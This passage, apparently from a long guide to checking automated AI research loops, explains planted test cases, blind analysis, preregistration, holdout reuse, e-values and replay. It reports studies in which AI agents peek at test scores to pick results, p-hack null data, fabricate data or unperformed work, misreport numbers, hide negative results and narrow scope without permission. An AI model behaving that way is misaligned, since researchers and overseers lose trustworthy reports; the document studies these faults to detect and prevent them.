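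The analysts had found the signal but seemed to have misread it. They placed it in the wrong part of the sky, and it looked like a merger of two black holes, although the planted signal was for a black hole and a neutron star. The mistakes were in the injection software, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error for one detector. With these errors taken into account, the analysis gave the right values. Researchers who plant a known answer therefore also need to check that they planted it correctly.

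*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes an earlier exercise in which a planted signal fell in a period of strong ground motion that a data-quality filter had excluded. The analysts planned to look for strong candidates in the excluded data, but the organisers revealed the signal's details first. The exercise could no longer show whether this second search would have found the signal without that information.

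Secretly planted signals can also cast doubt on real ones. When scientists first detected a real gravitational wave in September 2015, they had to rule out another planted test signal, according to a talk by LIGO (2017). They learned that nobody had convened an injection team, and they confirmed from the electronic logbook that no signal had been injected at that time.

### Hiding the answer during the analysis

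Blind analysis uses real data but hides the result until the analysts have fixed their method. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, gives the example of KTeV, an experiment on particle decay, whose software displayed

hidden result = (1 or −1) × true result + C

The software set the sign and the constant C at random and hid both from the analysts. They could see that a correction changed the result, but not whether it moved the result towards the value they expected.

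The method guards against a habit that *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes. Experimenters look for bugs when their result disagrees with the accepted one and stop looking once it agrees, so errors that favour the accepted value remain. A closed loop can do the same if it re-examines only its surprising results. The loop can often still work when a hidden constant is added to every result, because this does not change which experimental setting gives the highest result, but a hidden minus sign would send the search in the wrong direction.

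*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that physics has little evidence of experimenter bias, and that blinding makes it harder to study unforeseen errors. The evidence from biology and medicine is stronger, though mixed. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) compared 83 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology and found effects about 27% larger in those without blinding, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) avoided most of that problem by pooling 83 trials that made the comparison within the same trial. Odds ratios were about 14% more favourable when the people assessing patients knew who had received the treatment.

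Blinding seems to help more when the measurement requires more judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports substantial exaggeration for subjective outcomes, but almost none when objective and subjective outcomes are combined. In animal research, *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* found no overall effect across 7,140 comparisons, but a small one for behavioural scores. A loop gains more from blinding a model that interprets images or ambiguous spectra than from blinding a balance, where the gain is small. Replacing gene names with meaningless identifiers blinded a model in this way and had a large effect.

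### Running the test on a loop

An operator needs more planted cases to detect rarer failures. If agents ignore reversed evidence 39% of the time, as the Claude agents did, five different cases have a 92% chance of exposing at least one failure. Showing that failures are rare takes many more cases. A loop that passes ten cases without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. It has to pass 59 without a failure to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

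The planted cases should cover different questions, since repeated runs on one question mostly show how the loop handles that question. Zhang and Li ran each of their 18 questions three times per model, and the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence was still wide, from 39% to 80%. The set should also include intact versions, because a loop that changes its answers at random could otherwise appear to follow the data.

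Someone who does not run the loop should hold the key and store it where the agents cannot read it. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, which measures the magnetism of a particle called the muon, shifted the frequency of its master clock by a secret amount. Only two people outside the collaboration knew the true frequency, according to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022), and they revealed it after the collaboration had agreed unanimously that the analysis was ready. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) reports that the clock sat in a locked crate, which independent scientists checked every week. In a loop, the keyholder should reveal the key only after the system has stated its conclusion and finished any follow-up experiments.

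File metadata can accidentally reveal which files were edited. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents discovered that data had been swapped because a compressed file still contained an old file name. The data files also contained precomputed summaries, which would still have shown the original evidence after an edit. Zhang and Li therefore passed every version, including the original, through the same program, which removed the summaries, applied the edits to every copy of the measurements, and gave the files identical names and blank timestamps. Each run had its own randomly named folder and no web access. An operator can test such precautions by giving another agent only the metadata and asking it to pick out the edited files. In a physical laboratory, the operator needs to take the same care with barcodes, sample volumes and queue positions.

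LIGO and Virgo removed the planted signal before they published their search. Removing planted data from a closed loop may not be enough, because the loop learns from its results and may already have changed its hypotheses and plans. The operator should therefore run the test on a copy of the system and delete the copy afterwards.

### Errors that planted cases miss

Like a reference sample, a planted case tests only the steps it passes through. Moving LIGO's mirrors tested the detectors' readout, the software and the scientists' judgement. Editing a data file tests the analysis but not the instrument, so a loop that analyses edited files correctly may still rely on a robot that dispenses the wrong volume.

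The test also measures how a loop usually behaves, so it cannot certify a particular discovery. A loop that follows the evidence in 95% of planted cases may still have ignored it when making that discovery. Because the tester needs a known answer, the planted cases also tend to be simpler than real research. A single statistic could settle only 22 of the 193 questions in the single-cell benchmark.

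The most serious weakness of planting known answers is that it can miss a mistaken assumption the tester shares with the loop. A tester who assumed, as the A-Lab did, that crystals are perfectly ordered would have planted only ordered ones, and the software could have passed every time.

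## Analysing results without choosing the favourable ones

A loop that measures accurately and follows its data can still report false discoveries if it analyses the same data in several ways and reports only the analysis with the most favourable result. This is post-hoc selection, which researchers call p-hacking when the aim is a statistically significant result. Automation makes it easier because an agent can run hundreds of analyses in the time a person needs for one.

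### Twenty tests at the 5% level

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. Testing at the 5% level therefore means accepting a false positive in 5% of experiments where there is no effect. If an agent runs 20 independent tests at this level and none of the effects is real, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one false positive.

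If the agent reports all 20 tests, the reader can correct for them. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each test has to reach 0.25%, and the chance of any false positive drops to 4.9%. But the correction requires a complete list of the analyses the agent might have reported, including those it would have tried if the data had looked different. Nobody has that list when the agent invents its analyses as it goes.

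Choosing which analysis to report can increase false positives even when an agent is not searching for a significant result. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an agent with two possible analyses. The agent reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value, so it is more likely to report the first analysis when the result is stronger. If there is no effect, the first analysis is significant in 5% of all experiments, but in 9.75% of those in which the agent reports it.

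### Which result an AI scientist reports

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit a model to the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and measure the final version once on the test data. If they use the test scores to choose between versions, the chosen version's score is partly due to luck.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, follow this rule. The systems worked on research projects about an invented puzzle involving strings of coloured shapes. Luo and colleagues took five candidate results from each of 20 projects per system, with the candidates ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then made a copy of each set with only the test scores reversed, so that the best candidate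 on the other data had the worst test score. Each system's own selection step chose from each version ten times per project, giving 200 trials per version for each system.

| Candidate chosen | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best on training and validation data | 82% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
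| Worst on training and validation data | 0% | 49% | 1% | 10% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate in almost half of the trials with reversed scores. If the selection step had ignored the test scores, its choices would have been about the same whether or not the scores were reversed. A careful reviewer would suspect a mistake in a candidate that does badly on its training data and very well on the test data. The problem arises because both systems are designed to show the test scores to the selection step, so developers could fix it by hiding those scores until the system has chosen. A reader of the finished paper can rarely detect this kind of selection without the trace log.

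Luo and colleagues also looked for other kinds of cheating but found none. To test whether the systems trained on the test data, they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so that a method that had not done so could not reliably score above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs, including three perfect scores. However, its code showed that it had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, which its papers did not always disclose.

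The systems also did not pick the measure of accuracy that made their results look best. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the prompt listed two equally valid measures. When one was listed first, the system reported only that one in all 20 runs, and when the other was first, it usually reported both. It chose benchmarks just as arbitrarily, taking the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it chose any. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy benchmarks, but only when it could see the best scores of earlier methods. Benchmarks from the easiest of five difficulty levels then rose from 18% to 47% of its choices.

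### Coding agents that need a finding

Luo and colleagues tested two systems in one field, using models that newer ones have since surpassed. Gunsilius and colleagues tested the latest coding agents, which write and run their own analysis code, on 100 simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each dataset had nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, measured after six and 12 months. That makes 18 tests before the agent varies anything else, and 18 independent tests would give a 60% chance of at least one false positive. The researchers prompted the agents for "one compelling, defensible finding".

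| Agent's model | Share of datasets with a significant finding |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

The same happened with real data. Gunsilius and colleagues took a published study of a workplace wellness programme and shuffled the record of who had taken part, which removed any true effect. They did this 34 times, and GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect every time.

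Yet on data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined a request for the "most statistically compelling finding", explaining that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data would overstate the evidence. Its choice of analysis did not depend on whether the result was significant. The model sometimes recognised the study, but it behaved the same way after the researchers disguised the data. Since it also reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, its good behaviour on one dataset is weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

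The agents often disclosed what they had done. Three of the four corrected nearly all of their significant findings for multiple testing, typically for more than 300 tests, but they always returned the uncorrected p-value as the headline result. Only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings gave the corrected figure in their opening. A careful human reader might find the correction further down, but a loop that passes only the headline result to its next round would lose it.

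The corrections were also inconsistent. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer statistically significant. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the model on parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. It chose 129 different analyses across those reruns, so its original list of 26 was too short for a valid correction.

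An agent can also keep the same estimates but change the rule for judging them. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told Claude Code to look for the defensible result that best fitted the hypothesis. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from two in 20 to 18 in 20, but the share of estimates that were significant in the predicted direction rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be chance.

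### Preregistration

Preregistration removes the choice by making it before the data exist:

1. The researcher writes down the hypothesis, the outcome, the rules for excluding data, the statistical test and the result that would count as support.
2. A public registry stores the plan with a date, so that nobody can quietly change it.
3. The researcher collects the data and runs the planned analysis.
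4. The researcher reports that result whatever it is, and labels every other analysis as exploratory.

If the plan settles every analysis choice in advance, a test at the 5% significance level has a 5% false-positive rate again. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan before the experiment and agrees to publish the result even if it is null, so the researcher has less reason to p-hack.

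Without such a plan, human researchers can do what the coding agents did. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell, which had 18 papers retracted after investigators found that its researchers had re-analysed data until something was significant.

The evidence that preregistration helps is encouraging but indirect. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American heart-disease trials published before 2000 found a benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become normal. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. These differences are so large that selective reporting probably explains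 part of them. But standard care for heart disease had also improved, which made a new treatment's benefit harder to show, and psychologists may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

Fixing the analysis plan in advance reduces flexibility. If an agent thinks of a better analysis after seeing the data, it needs new data to confirm the result. A closed-loop system can often get that data by running the experiment again. The plan must also include the rule for reaching a verdict, and ordinary software should apply that rule. When researchers told Claude Code to seek confirmation, the number of its conclusions that quoted a rule fixed in advance fell from 10 out of 20 to 2 out of 20.

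### Locking the analysis of each batch

A loop usually receives its data in batches, so it can fix its analysis afresh before each one. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, call this rule Lock Before Reveal. They apply it to randomised experiments, in which an agent searches for background data that make the estimate of a treatment's effect more precise. Each round has four steps:

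1. The agent proposes changes to the analysis.
2. The software locks the analysis it will use for the next batch.
3. It reveals the batch, analyses it once and adds the result permanently to the overall estimate.
4. It uses the same batch to decide which of the agent's proposals to adopt for later batches.

The estimate is then unbiased however the agent searches, as long as the experimenter assigns the treatment at random with known probabilities. In a test with no true effect, eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments. When the models could search the complete data for ten rounds, they reported a false positive in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments. With locked analyses, the range was 5.4% to 7.9%, and the average was 6.8%, still above the expected 5%. Searching does not explain the excess, because the models' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, had a false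 positive rate of 7.5%.

These rates are far below those in the simulations by Gunsilius and colleagues. The models here could change only how they adjusted one estimate, whereas the coding agents could also choose the outcome and the group of people to study. Limiting an agent's choices is therefore a partial safeguard.

Locking also wastes little data. He and colleagues compared it with the traditional method, which searches on some batches and estimates the effect from the rest. Setting aside three of ten batches made the confidence intervals 2% to 7% wider than with no adjustment, depending on the model. Lock Before Reveal used all ten batches and made the intervals 13% to 17% narrower.

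### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration offers less protection when a language model is the measuring instrument. A researcher might ask a model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after some treatment, and reword the prompt until the answer is yes. The researcher can do all this before registering the plan, because both the diaries and the model are already available. Thomas and colleagues propose running the final analysis on a model that nobody has been able to try:

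1. The researcher develops the prompt and settings on current models.
2. The researcher registers them with the statistical test and precise rules for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, using two tasks. One was to detect AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, which they assumed contained none. The other was to say which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the later day half the time. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the resulting percentage was at least three points too high. The next model failed to reproduce 17 of 23 hacks in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second. In a run they preregistered, the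 next model failed to reproduce six of seven hacks.

The food diary results show the extent of this protection. About 24% of all valid combinations of model and prompt passed the three-point threshold, and prompts that passed on one model passed on the next 27% of the time. Tuning a prompt on today's models therefore gave almost no advantage on the next model, but waiting for that model did not make it any more accurate than usual.

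Thomas and colleagues added real effects to the food-diary data. These were about as easy to detect with the next model as with a repeat on the same model. The average wait for a new model was 14.5 days, which is too long for every round of a loop but reasonable before publishing a claim.

### Held-out data and how to reuse them

When the data already exist, an operator can withhold part of them from the agent. The agent explores the rest and commits to a hypothesis and an analysis, and the operator then runs that analysis once on the withheld data. The agent therefore can't tailor its analysis to the withheld data, but it has less data to explore and the final test has less statistical power.

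A loop will tend to reuse its held-out data, which can quickly make them unreliable as a test. Suppose the data record 1,000 coin flips and the loop submits 101 rules that guess at random. It receives each rule's score, keeps the rules that scored above 50%, reverses the others and combines them all by majority vote. The vote combines the rules' small chance advantages on these flips, so it will be right on about 60% of them but only 50% of new ones. A Bonferroni correction for 102 tests does not catch this, because any score above about 55% would still count as significant. The correction assumes that the tests were fixed in advance, but the loop built its last rule from the earlier scores.

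Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to reuse held-out data safely by revealing less about them. Their method, Thresholdout, works like this:

1. The loop explores its training data freely and submits a quantity to check, such as the accuracy of a rule.
2. The software calculates that quantity on both the training data and the held-out data.
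3. If the two figures are close, the software replies only that they agree.
4. If they differ, it returns the held-out figure with some random noise added.

For most of the 101 rules in the coin example, the software would reply only that the training and held-out figures agree, so its replies would not reveal which rules had been lucky on the held-out flips. The loop could still build a vote from the rules that were lucky on the training data. That vote would score about 60% on the training data and 50% on the held-out data, and the software would report the difference.

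The answers stay close to the truth even when each question depends on earlier answers. The number of questions the software can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the figures disagree grows no faster than the square of that size. However, the answers are vaguer, and the loop must start with a fairly large held-out set.

A related method by Dwork and colleagues gives yes-or-no answers to a wider range of questions. Ten such answers can lead the loop to at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different analyses, so the risk of a false result is at most 1,024 times the risk for one analysis fixed in advance. That limit is acceptable if the original risk is one in a million, but not if it is one in 20.

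### Adding up evidence with e-values

Researchers often want a loop to keep running tests until it has enough evidence. This doesn't work with ordinary p-values, because an agent that keeps testing until p falls below 0.05 will eventually succeed by chance. Popper, the system that lowered a strong model's accuracy in the tests by Yu and colleagues, solves this problem with e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if there is no effect.

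An e-value can be read as the payout on a one-pound bet against the hypothesis of no effect. If there is no effect, the gambler gets back no more than one pound on average. A gambler who starts with one pound and bets everything on each test then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 pounds. This limit holds whenever the gambler stops, so a loop can check its total after every test.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe the steps:

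1. One agent proposes a test of something that should be true if the null hypothesis (that there is no effect) is true. It does so without seeing the data for the test.
2. A language model checks that the test is relevant.
3. Another agent runs the test and reports a p-value.
4. The software converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones.
5. The system declares the hypothesis supported if the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. Otherwise it proposes another test, up to a fixed limit.

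The conversion formula is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ (kappa) is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = ½, this becomes e = 1/(2√p). In one of the examples given by Huang, Jin and colleagues, Popper tested whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does ZAP70's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
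| Is ZAP70 active in the same tissues as the pathway's genes? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that alter ZAP70's activity also alter the pathway's? | None (test failed) | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare mutations in ZAP70 go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The product passed 20 after the fourth test. The published total implies that the failed test counted as 0.5. Every unsuccessful test shrinks the product, so an agent cannot improve its chances by running weak tests and disregarding them.

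E-values require strong evidence. A single test has to reach p = 0.0006 to support a hypothesis on its own. If every test in a loop came out at exactly p = 0.05, the loop would need four of them.

The guarantee also depends on the agents choosing suitable tests. If the null hypothesis is true, the statement each test tries to refute must also be true. The second test in the table may break this rule, because two genes can be active in the same tissues when the same type of immune cell uses both, even if neither regulates the other. Without that test, the product would be only 5.8.

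The p-values must be valid too. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes an agent that noticed a few extreme data points but still ran a linear regression that those points dominated. The regression gave a highly significant result, but a rank-based test did not. Multiplying e-values would carry such a mistake into the final verdict.

### Replaying the agent

An agent differs from a human analyst in one useful way, which is that the operator can reset it and run it again on different data. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result, and then correct the p-value. Their method, selective replay, needs no plan made in advance:

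1. The agent analyses the full data and reports an analysis with a p-value, p.
2. The software draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's analysis code on each.
3. It sorts the subsamples into a favourable group, where the p-value is no higher than p, and an unfavourable group.
4. It resets the agent and gives it the original prompt with subsamples from both groups.
5. It records how often the agent chooses the same analysis again in the favourable group (a₁) and in the unfavourable group (a₀).

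The corrected p-value is

p × a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in favourable and unfavourable replays, the p-value stays the same. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna reported that a higher minimum wage had increased employment, with p = 0.025. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable replays and 7.2% of the unfavourable ones, so the corrected p-value is 0.043. The upper bound on this value, which allows for the limited number of replays, was 0.052, so the result narrowly missed significance.

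In the simulated employment trials with no effect, replay reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%. In the shuffled versions of three real studies, it reduced them from 97% to 5.9%.

Replay takes a lot of computation and can miss real effects. The minimum-wage correction took 3,000 replays. When the simulated programme had a moderate real effect, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time, compared with 49% for selective replay. In 19 of the 99 usable simulations without an effect, the agent did not choose the original analysis in any replay, so the method could not estimate a corrected p-value. Replay works best when the prompt is narrow enough for the agent to repeat its choice fairly often.

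The guarantee is also approximate and applies to large samples of independent cases. It requires the agent to describe its analysis truthfully. The operator must also write the prompt without looking at the data, because the replays cannot reproduce a person's decision to reword the prompt after a disappointing result.

### Biased measurements pass all of these checks

These safeguards protect against luck by comparing a result with what chance would produce if there were no effect. The comparison rests on the assumption that, without an effect, the measurements would show no difference on average. A systematic error breaks that assumption. Suppose a robot measures how cloudy yeast samples are to see whether a compound makes yeast grow faster. If the compound is coloured and the sensor registers the colour as extra cloudiness, treated samples will appear to grow faster even when the compound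 does nothing.

A preregistered analysis will still report this difference. Held-out samples contain the same error, and Thresholdout will confirm that the figures agree, because its guarantee covers only new data from the same source. Assigning the compound at random and locking the analysis do not help either, since every sample that receives the compound also receives its colour. Selective replay does not change the p-value if the agent would have chosen the same analysis anyway. With e-values, the false evidence even grows as batches are added. If every batch gives p = 0.01, each e-value is 5, and the product reaches 25 after two batches.

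The drift in the diamond experiment was discovered only because a control failed. A loop should therefore register its controls with its main analysis and state which control results would invalidate the run. For the yeast, one such control would be a blank containing the compound and growth medium but no yeast.

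## Checking the written report against the record

An AI agent can follow its data and its planned analysis but still misdescribe the work in its report. Most readers see only that report. The record behind it consists of the code, raw outputs, discarded runs and a trace log of every step the agent took. An auditor can compare the report with this record to find errors that can't be seen in the text alone.

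### What a report can hide

A report may describe work that the agent never did. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that scored two historical texts for how far they blamed heredity or environment. Its report claimed a cross-check against a catalogue of 44 statements from the texts. The code contained no such catalogue, only 21 scores that the agent itself had assigned. An AI grader that did not compare the report with the code gave it full marks.

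An agent can also invent data. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a machine-sensor data file that had column headings but no readings. The agent reported loading 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3 °C and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that did not exist.

Discarded runs matter because the best result from many runs is partly due to luck. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by the research group Epoch AI in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and mentioned this selection barely or not at all. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

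Contrary evidence is harder to notice when the report mentions it and then explains it away. In a case from Fei and colleagues, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro tested whether models could detect slipping in signals it had simulated. No model exceeded 85% accuracy, so the agent declared the hypothesis refuted. In its discussion, the agent asked whether the simulated data might be harder than real data and conceded, "This is plausible." It then dismissed the objection with three arguments that did not address it. Accuracy had reached 100% in an earlier version of the simulation with larger slips, which was strong evidence for the objection.

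### Nine agents and 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* measured how often agents' papers match their records. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. All the experiments were computational. The agents had the original papers, code and data, no time limit, and up to five rounds to review and improve their work.

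The check had four steps:

1. The scientists stated what a successful follow-up would have to include, and the researchers turned this into a list of specific questions. A separate list covered integrity, such as whether each reported number matched an entry in the logs.
2. The agents received all of these conditions before they started.
3. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, read each paper with its code and logs and answered the questions. It did this four times per paper.
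4. A paper passed a question if at least three of the four gradings passed it, and it passed the integrity check only if it passed every integrity question.

No paper met all the conditions, and only one was both complete and free of integrity faults. The integrity check failed 114 papers. In 90 papers the description did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent reported work it had not done. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

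| Agent's model | Papers that passed the integrity check, out of 15 | Integrity questions passed | Other questions passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Six others | 0 each | 54% to 67% | 44% to 71% |

A single failed question was enough to fail a paper, but the six weaker agents would have had no passes even if the threshold had been 90% of the questions. One of the six, Claude Opus 5, passed 60% of the integrity questions, compared with 90% for its successor, Opus 5.5. Newer models therefore seem to report their work much more accurately, though GPT-6 Astra still failed on four of 15 papers.

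GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers. To see whether the choice of judge mattered, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the 135 papers. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by open-weight models, so the ranking may be more reliable than the count of 114.

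The researchers also read the records of 64 attempts by hand. In 58 of them, the agent treated a limited check as proof that the work was complete, like the agent that reported 41 of 41 experiments finished after leaving four out of its schedule. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

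### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results from 18 of the papers and found no proper support for 53. In 47 of those 53 cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were misplaced in this way. The 85 papers with contradicted numbers therefore don't necessarily show that agents often make results up.

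One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but it was the baseline that had achieved that figure. Another reported that its method needed 1.57 times as many quantum operations, but 1.57 appeared in the files only as a running time in seconds. The original judge's notes describe similar slips in the text, such as a claim of 400 training rounds where the logs recorded 320.

Many of these errors look like poor record-keeping, but in a closed loop they can do as much harm as invented numbers, because the system may choose its next experiment based on a baseline's score.

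### Flaws that agents found and left in place

Fei and colleagues looked at a wider range of failures. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields, withheld the papers' findings and ran eight agents on each task. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An AI judge then read the full record of all 800 runs and looked for 45 kinds of failure.

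| Failure | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| The agent identified a serious flaw and delivered the report without fixing it | 82.5% |
| The report exaggerated the findings or concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| The conclusion did not follow from the experiment | 77.5% |
| The code differed from the method described | 72.1% |
| The agent acknowledged contrary evidence and ignored it in its conclusion | 60.8% |

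In one run, an agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting the load on heating and cooling systems. The abstract opened by reporting that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network explained only 8% of the variation in the data, so it had barely learned anything. The agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review, but it neither retrained the network nor changed the abstract.

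The rates in the table are probably less exact than they look. The judge found an average of 16 kinds of failure per run, which suggests that it counted minor cases too. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, about 85% of its labels were right. Fei and colleagues are also less confident in the categories that require more judgement, including the one with the 82.5% figure. Even so, the forecasting example shows why an auditor should read the agent's own criticism of its work, which may already contain the most important objection.

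The rate of fabricated results varied much more between models than the rates of the failures in the table. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated results in three of 100 runs and Qwen3.7-Max in 36 of 100.

### Pressure to finish

Yang and colleagues studied what agents do when they cannot honestly finish a task. They wrote 33 scenarios, each with an obstacle such as an empty data file or a missing password for a required service. Seven models attempted every scenario: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.5, GLM 5 Pro and Kimi 2.5 Pro. Of the 231 runs, 34.2% had an integrity problem. This figure includes sloppy work, and the researchers classed 15.6% of the runs as misconduct. They found misconduct in one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 33 runs and in 12 of Kimi's.

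These rates do not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary research, because the scenarios left no honest way to complete the task and the instructions forbade the agents to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Yang and colleagues removed those instructions and repeated the three scenarios with missing data. The agents still made up data in 56% of runs, compared with 57% before, but they hid it in 3.2% of runs, down from 20.6%. An operator should therefore tell the agent that "the data are insufficient" is an acceptable result. This will probably make the reports more candid, but somebody still has to check where the data came from.

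Difficulties during a run can also lead an agent to abandon its plan. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce machine-learning papers with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the research, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, which like Gemini 2.5 Pro are now old models, wrote the code and the text. In one attempt, the agent had completed only 1% of the training steps when it ran into computing limits. It then replaced the planned method with a simpler one that left out the idea being tested. A report based on the original plan would have described an experiment that the agent never ran.

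Three of the four attempts failed. The fourth led to a paper that passed a code audit and appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. But people stopped most of the failed experiments and edited the successful paper twice, the second time to tone down its claims. The success is therefore weak evidence that the agents could have reported their work accurately on their own.

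### What reviewers gain from the record

Luo and colleagues, who found AI scientists selecting results by their test scores, also tried to detect such faults with an AI auditor. The auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. The logs helped most in detecting selection faults, such as a biased choice of benchmarks or results, and the code helped in detecting faulty implementations.

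An accuracy of 74% still leaves many false alarms. Luo and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.75, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were correct. If half of the cases contained a fault, these two figures imply that the auditor caught about 78% of the faults and raised a false alarm in about 30% of the sound cases. At those rates, if one paper in ten were faulty, more than three quarters of the alarms would be false, so an alarm alone would not justify rejecting a paper, though it would be a reason to check the record.

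Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared the two kinds of review on 117 computer-science papers written by Codex (GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (K2.5). One AI reviewer scored the papers from the manuscripts alone, and a panel of the same three agents scored them with access to the code and logs as well. The researchers then inspected every paper by hand.

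| Agent | Score from the manuscript alone (out of 10) | Score with code and logs | Papers that contradicted their own code or results | Papers with fabricated references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Judged by its manuscripts alone, Claude Code did as well as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, where the average score was 5.42. Its lead over Codex almost disappeared when the reviewers could see the record. Scores may have fallen partly because the new panel of reviewers was stricter. The inspection by hand, which did not depend on either set of scores, showed a large difference in reliability that the manuscript scores had hidden. Codex's papers were less impressive, but they contradicted the record far less often.

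### An audit in order

An auditor can start with the cheapest checks:

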